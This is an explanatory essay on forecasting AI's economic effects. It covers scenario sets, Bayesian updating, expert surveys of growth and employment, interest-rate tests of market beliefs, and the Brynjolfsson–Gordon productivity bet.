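These scenarios assume a pace of automation, and the model by Korinek and Suh described earlier derives wages and output from it. If AGI arrived in 2028 and wages kept rising, the aggressive scenario would have been right about the date, but something in the economic model would have been wrong.

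A policy that does reasonably well in all three scenarios can be a good choice even if nobody agrees on which is most likely. Korinek suggests, for example, a "seed" universal basic income, a small payment to everyone that would be affordable under business as usual and that the government could increase quickly if wages collapsed.

Korinek also lists signs that AGI is approaching: automated research breakthroughs, more money going into AI, faster progress on benchmarks, and wider use. None comes with a threshold, so almost any year of AI news could seem to confirm the aggressive scenario.

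### Scenarios graded by severity

Policymakers often want to know what they would have to cope with if things got worse. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out of a December 2025 workshop and scenario exercise with the University of Virginia, recommends treating AI as a "macro-critical transition" rather than an ordinary technology shock. It considers the policy implications of several scenarios for how AI spreads. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in the Chicago Fed survey instead describe what AI can do, so scenarios with similar names in different sets may not match.

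The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2026, are also graded. They derive GDP, wages and unemployment from assumptions about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how it affects workers. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so, as explained earlier, the actual results for 2030 could count against the model but not against a scenario.

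A government can use such a set of scenarios as a stress test, even if the extreme scenario is unlikely. If it budgets for unemployment benefits based on the substantial scenario's 4.6% unemployment, and the cost of benefits is proportional to unemployment, it will have less than 40% of the money it needs in the extreme scenario, where unemployment is nearly 12%.

Grading the scenarios from modest to extreme can mislead. Growth and job losses rise together across the set, so it leaves out a future with many job losses and little growth. So-so automation, which replaces workers but saves firms little, could lead to that future. In that case, a government that used GDP to judge which scenario it was in would think it was in the modest one.

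### Updating the odds

To test a set of scenarios, look for an event that is likely in one and unlikely in the others. When you find out whether it happened, update with this rule:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in scenario A ÷ chance of the evidence in scenario B)

Suppose you give Korinek's business-as-usual, baseline and aggressive scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. You test them by asking whether AI will complete at least 70% of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028, as judged by human graders. The best result in July 2026 was 15.8%. All the probabilities below are invented.

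| | Business as usual | Baseline | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching 70% | 10% | 35% | 90% |
| Before × chance | 5% | 10.5% | 18% |
| **Probability if AI reaches 70%** | **15%** | **31%** | **54%** |
| **Probability if it doesn't** | **68%** | **29%** | **3%** |

The three products in the third row add up to 33.5%, the overall chance of reaching 70%. Dividing each product by 33.5% gives the fourth row. The odds of the aggressive scenario relative to business as usual start at 2 to 5. Reaching 70% is nine times as likely in the aggressive scenario, so observing it raises those odds to 18 to 5.

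The probability of the baseline scenario hardly changes whichever way the test turns out. Someone who mainly wants to know about AGI in the 2030s would need a different question.

Most events are much less informative. If you think there is a 99% chance in every scenario that some AI model will set a benchmark record next year, a new record shouldn't change how likely you think each scenario is. Some of *AI 2027*'s successes are like this. The AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the story came out. Such a hit isn't evidence for superhuman AI in 2027, even though it makes the story look accurate.

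It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose AI then passes a second test of freelance work. Multiplying by nine again would raise the odds for the aggressive scenario from 18:5 to about 32:1. But AI that passed the first test would probably pass the second in any scenario. If its chance of passing the second is 95% in the aggressive scenario and 80% in business as usual, the odds should rise only to about 4.3:1.

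People will disagree about the chances, so they should write down their estimates before the result is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly set out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for Anthropic's forecast to be likely, so that readers could start checking before the deadline.

### Vivid detail

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. If a scenario contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

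But detail can make a story feel more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

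In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it's still valuable to work through specific ones. Parts of the story can also be likely even if the whole is not. For example, a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 even if China never merges its AI companies.

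Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can also make a scenario too fast. Suppose AI has to pass five milestones in sequence, each of which takes four months with 60% probability and a year with 40% probability. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will have AI pass all five in 20 months. But the chance of no delays is only 8%, and the median time is 36 months. A writer can avoid this by estimating the total time first and then including a typical number of delays in the scenario.

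### Missing futures and bundled changes

The real future may not be among the listed scenarios. Updating their probabilities won't show this, because those probabilities always add up to 100%. If an event had a 1% chance in one scenario and 0.1% in the other, and you started with even odds, seeing it happen would make you 91% confident in the first, even though the event was very unlikely in both. It therefore helps to include a "none of these" option and give it more weight when every listed scenario assigned a low probability to what happened.

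In their latest forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume there will be no deliberate slowdown in AI development, which is an important omission. They also call for companies to pause development, and if companies did, nobody could score their 2027 forecast.

Scenarios also tend to change several things at once. In Korinek and colleagues' set, the share of work done with AI in 2030 is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, where AI is both more capable and more widely used. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it only as much as in the modest one, the share would be 10%. A government could run that mixed case to see how much of the risk depends on adoption, which it may be able to influence. However, adoption could also depend on how capable AI is.

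### What a single number hides

The best reply to these criticisms is that writing a scenario forces people to state assumptions they can leave out when they give only a number. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that trying to describe the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Someone who only says "AGI by 2030" doesn't have to explain who will pay for the computers or what governments will do in the meantime.

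The published calculations are at least as useful as the story. Lifland and Jurkovic both had a median of 2027 with the time-horizon method, even though Lifland's estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Readers who saw only the medians would have missed this disagreement. If AI could do tasks that take people two months but still couldn't replace AI companies' programmers, that would count against Jurkovic's estimate much more than Lifland's.

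## What experts forecast and what market prices imply

Scenario writers often don't say how likely their scenarios are. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters how likely each scenario was and what economic results they would expect if it happened. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

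Respondents first considered three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Largely automated labs quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take days or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person a day | Almost all those that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
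| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| **Economists' average probability** | **38.6%** | **47.4%** | **14.0%** |

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable at it as a professional and costs no more. Each scenario's probability is the chance that a panel of experts would choose it most often at the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

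### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Respondents then forecast the US economy twice, first taking everything into account (the unconditional forecast) and then assuming each scenario in turn. These are the medians for 2050, with growth averaged over the five years before:

| | Recent figure | Economists, unconditional | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
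| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income (2023 dollars) | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

If AI progress is rapid, AI experts expect much faster growth than economists do, but a lower income for the typical household. They presumably think that more of the gains will go to the owners of capital.

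The unemployment forecasts look mild because most people who lose work would leave the labour force. With 55% participation and 6% unemployment, about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with 60% at the start of 2025. The share would be just under 50% on the AI experts' figures.

Karger and colleagues describe the economists' forecasts as large shifts with historical parallels. That is right for growth, which averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, but less convincing for labor force participation. They compare a rate of 55% with the years before women entered the workforce in large numbers, but the rate has never been below about 58% since the monthly series began in 1948.

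The figure of 10 million lost jobs comes from comparing the economists' forecasts for 2050 in the rapid and slow scenarios. Labour force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario, which is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, rounded down to 10 million. This counts only people leaving the labour force. Including the extra unemployment would raise the figure to about 12 million.

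These forecasts are still far from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. If progress were rapid, GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the unconditional forecast, labour's share would be a tenth smaller, and about 7% fewer people would be working. Pay per worker would therefore be about 20% higher. This estimate is rough because the medians come from separate questions.

Economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their median 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and for participation from 45.5% to 61%.

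Economists and the public both expected growth of about 2.5% up to 2030, but they differed on policy. 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% of them supported.

### Why economists expect so little extra growth

The economists' most common reason was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030, rising to 62% in 2050. Other reasons included ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

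Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect it in 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as professionals. By Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, 3.5% growth would mean machines taking over only about 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% since 1950. Economists who forecast 3.5% growth must expect strong bottlenecks, heavy regulation or a lot of work that people refuse to hand over.

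### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Two people can forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect different results from the same AI. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues divide the variance of the forecasts into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
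|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2% (0.6) |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

Together they give rapid progress a 25% chance. Their average growth forecast is 7.6% if progress is rapid, because A's answer gets four times the weight of B's, and 2.24% otherwise. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen is

> 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.4

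This is 89% of the total variance of 6.05. Most of that 89% is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. We can find the part due to disagreement by applying the same two growth rates to both forecasters. A's 40% then gives expected growth of 4.4%, and B's 10% gives 2.8%. The variance between those two numbers is 0.65, or 11% of the total. Disagreement about growth within each scenario adds only 3%, so A and B disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

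For the real economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, it was the other way round:

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| **Disagreement about growth within a scenario** | **3%** | **16.1%** |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| **Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are** | **11%** | **0.3%** |

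Disagreement about AI's effects has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points of annual growth, while disagreement about AI's capabilities contributes less than 0.1 percentage points.

Economists disagree about how capable AI will be, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance below 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If the gap between scenarios in the example were one point instead of 5.36, A and B's disagreement (40% versus 10%) would produce only a twenty-ninth as much variance. Disagreement about capabilities would contribute much more in a group who all believed rapid progress meant 20% growth.

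The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve range from 0.07 to 2.8 percentage points. The other two, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which machines take over most or all work. This supports Cunningham's view, because the largest forecasts are the ones that assume the most capable AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly traces the range of published forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test.

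However, the forecasters chose their assumptions about AI and their economic models together. The survey asked everyone to assume the same AI capabilities, and most economists then expected growth of about 3.5%, not 18%. So most economists would not forecast explosive growth just because they expected AI to outperform people at most work soon. Cunningham's view seems right for published models, while the survey is better evidence about economists in general.

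### Problems with the survey

Each scenario combines assumptions about AI progress in research, creative work and robotics. Two people can both assume the rapid scenario while imagining robots with different abilities, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about robots as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios made the same change, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

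The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This can't explain much of the 16.1%, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%.

A more serious problem with the forecasts for 2050 is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Suppose two economists agree about AI in 2030, but one expects progress to stop soon afterwards and the other expects machines to do all work by 2040. The survey would classify this disagreement about capabilities as one about effects.

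*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives a real example from a superforecaster who took part. He gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance in a similar survey in February 2026, and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the US economy about 260 times as large in those 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% growth. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the scenario made little difference to his forecast for 2050.

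He also doubts that capability and adoption can be separated so far ahead, since capable AI could start companies and mostly run them itself, without waiting for existing firms to reorganise.

Extreme forecasts like his had limited influence on the results. The survey reports medians, and the pooled distributions cap growth at 10% so that a few answers don't dominate the variance. That's sensible if the extreme answers are careless, but it also hides some of the disagreement about explosive growth.

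The survey showed respondents past data next to each question, which may have anchored their forecasts to the historical trend. It also showed them results from an earlier panel, whose members had on average expected 47.9% of experts to choose the moderate scenario. The economists then gave that scenario a 47.4% chance. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it would have been better to show the earlier panel's answer only after the economists had given theirs.

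About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The response rate was even lower for AI companies, where 30 of about 2,200 people on the list replied. Bayesian Investor wonders whether the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to spend a day on the survey. If so, the AI experts' 5.3% is too low to represent opinion in the industry. It's equally possible that people with strong views about AI were more eager to take part.

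The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. This lowered the rapid-scenario growth forecast for 2050 from 4.0% to 3.5% and the labor force participation forecast from 58% to 55%. The drop in participation is almost as large as the 3.3-point gap between the economists' rapid-scenario and unconditional forecasts.

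### The forecasts so far

AI has already gone beyond the part of the slow scenario in which humans still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than a year after the survey opened.

Progress on software jobs also looks faster than in the slow scenario. When the survey began, the best model could complete about half of software tasks that took people 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR. If that length doubled every 4.5 months, as Lifland and Jurkovic estimated, it would reach eight hours by about April 2026 and a 40-hour week by early 2027. But real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all five-day jobs, while METR's measure requires a success rate of only about half.

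AI performs less impressively on paid work in general. In July 2026 the best agent completed only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. A panel might already reject the slow scenario if it cared mostly about mathematics rather than finished client work. Forecasters who want a clear result could name one item from each area and score them separately.

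Labour force participation has fallen faster than the economists' median forecasts imply, and the labour share may have too. Participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, more than a third of the fall they expected by 2030, though updated population estimates may explain part of this. They also expected a labour share of 54.3% in 2030, or 52% if AI progress was rapid. Axios reported a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026, which is already below the 54.3% forecast if both use the same measure. AI may not have caused either change.

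The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated some of the questions in February and early March 2026. Its members were different people, so the comparison shows more than a change of mind:

| Economists' median | Original survey | February–March 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth up to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth up to 2030, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
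| Growth in 2050, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |

The 14% reported earlier is the average, which is higher than the median. The panel's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely but gave the same unconditional growth forecast for 2030. This fits the finding that their forecasts don't depend much on how capable they expect AI to be.

### Interest rates as a test

Investors can lose a lot of money by being wrong, while survey respondents lose little, so investors' behaviour may be better evidence of what they believe. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all the information investors have.

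Suppose you can lend $100 for a year. If you expect to be much richer next year, an extra $100 then will matter less to you than it does now, so you'll lend only at a high rate. If you think everyone may be dead next year, you'll also want a high rate, or you'll just spend the money. Either way, people save less and borrow more until the interest rate rises. In symbols:

> r ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × σ²

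Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes money useless, and g is expected growth in consumption. γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling your consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. The last term, in which σ is the standard deviation of growth, reflects people saving more when the future is uncertain.

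Ignoring uncertainty, if ρ is 0.5% and γ is 1, the interest rate is 2.5% with 2% growth and 10.5% with 10% growth. Adding a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe to 2% growth raises the rate to 4.5%. So high rates alone wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or feared catastrophe.

Uncertainty about growth usually has little effect on the rate. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of growth of two points, it lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If AI raised the standard deviation to 20 points, uncertainty would lower the rate by 8 points, which could offset much of the effect of expected growth.

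Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their later work finds that countries with faster actual and expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relationship, but they used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

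In 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong.

The test is good at ruling out near-certainty but poor at detecting moderate probabilities. Suppose that a 30-year bond would pay a real 2.5% a year if investors ignored AI, and that either a catastrophe or explosive growth would make its final payment practically worthless. (After 20 years of 30% growth, people would consume about 190 times as much, so an extra dollar would mean very little to them.)

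| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 8.1% |

A 20% chance of the most dramatic change in history would therefore add less than one percentage point to the interest rate. If investors agreed with the surveyed economists, who see a 14% chance of one extra point of growth, the rate would rise by only about 0.14 points with γ at 1. That is too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy.

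The real rate on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. If AI were the only reason, the rise would imply that investors had added roughly 25 percentage points to their probability of an outcome that makes the bond's repayment worthless. AI is very unlikely to be the only reason, since central banks had also raised interest rates sharply and governments were borrowing heavily.

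### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate AI from those other causes is to look at how markets react to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied US bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the simple version of the argument, impressive models should raise long-term yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices.

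Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The decline lasted about six weeks and began before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation isn't the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around them. Yields fell mainly when the date moved earlier, meaning that forecasters saw the release as a sign of faster progress. Yields did not change significantly when the date moved later. The pattern held when they left out up to three releases and when they adjusted for other economic news. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023–24, they also found that yields fell.

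Thirty releases are still a small sample, and the total effect is hard to reconcile with the overall change in yields. If every release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, yields would have fallen by about 3 points over the period, but long-term US yields rose. Either other forces pushed them up by even more, or much of the decline faded after the six weeks.

The falls also have several possible explanations, which imply very different beliefs about growth:

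| Explanation | What investors learned from an average release |
|---|---|
| Standard model, slower growth | Consumption will grow 0.049 points a year more slowly |
| Standard model, fewer extremes | The yearly chance of catastrophe or unlimited plenty is 0.098 points lower |
| More saving by the rich | More of AI's gains will go to people who save a lot |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth will make the debt easier to repay |

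The first two rows use γ = 2, so 0.049 points of growth have the same effect on yields as 0.098 points of risk.

The fourth explanation is nearly the opposite of the first. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 points. By the same ratio, a 0.1-point fall in yields would mean that investors expected growth to be about 0.014 points higher. But corporate bond yields also fell in Andrews and Farboodi's earlier version, so safer government debt probably doesn't fully explain the fall.

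*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* builds on the same method. Andrews and Farboodi report that in this follow-up work, yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Faster AI progress alone doesn't easily explain that difference. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though nobody has shown this.

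Andrews and Farboodi point out that comparing bonds due in the same year can narrow down the explanations. Extinction or unlimited plenty would make all payments in that year worthless, so a change in the probability of either should move the prices of all those bonds by the same percentage. If the price of one changed relative to another, something else must be involved.

### Objections to the interest-rate test

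Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less in the future. But suppose AI will lead to a $100,000 drug that adds 20 healthy years to people's lives. A dollar could then be worth more in the future than today, so people would save for the drug and interest rates could fall.

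In other models, interest rates can rise even before growth speeds up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to own more wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes up rates well before any breakthrough. The same expectation about AI can therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on the model.

It's also difficult to make money by correcting the market. An investor who expects explosive growth in 2040 could bet on rising interest rates, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed. An investor who bet on extinction could never collect. Some people who think catastrophe is likely will still save, because their savings matter only if it doesn't happen.

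The low rates of 2023 are still decent evidence that investors didn't think explosive growth or extinction was nearly certain within 30 years, but they are poor evidence that investors saw less than a 10% or 20% chance. The event study weakens the test further, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields can't show that investors are ignoring AI. Researchers could improve the test by stating in advance how government and corporate bond yields should each respond to the next set of AI releases.

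### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

A public bet can avoid these problems of interpretation because both sides agree on the measure in advance. In a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that US productivity outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

Productivity has grown by about 2.3% a year since late 2019, so Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Gordon would win only if growth averaged less than about 0.8% a year from now until the end of 2029. But the bet doesn't mention AI, and most of the improvement began before generative AI, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had contributed almost nothing.
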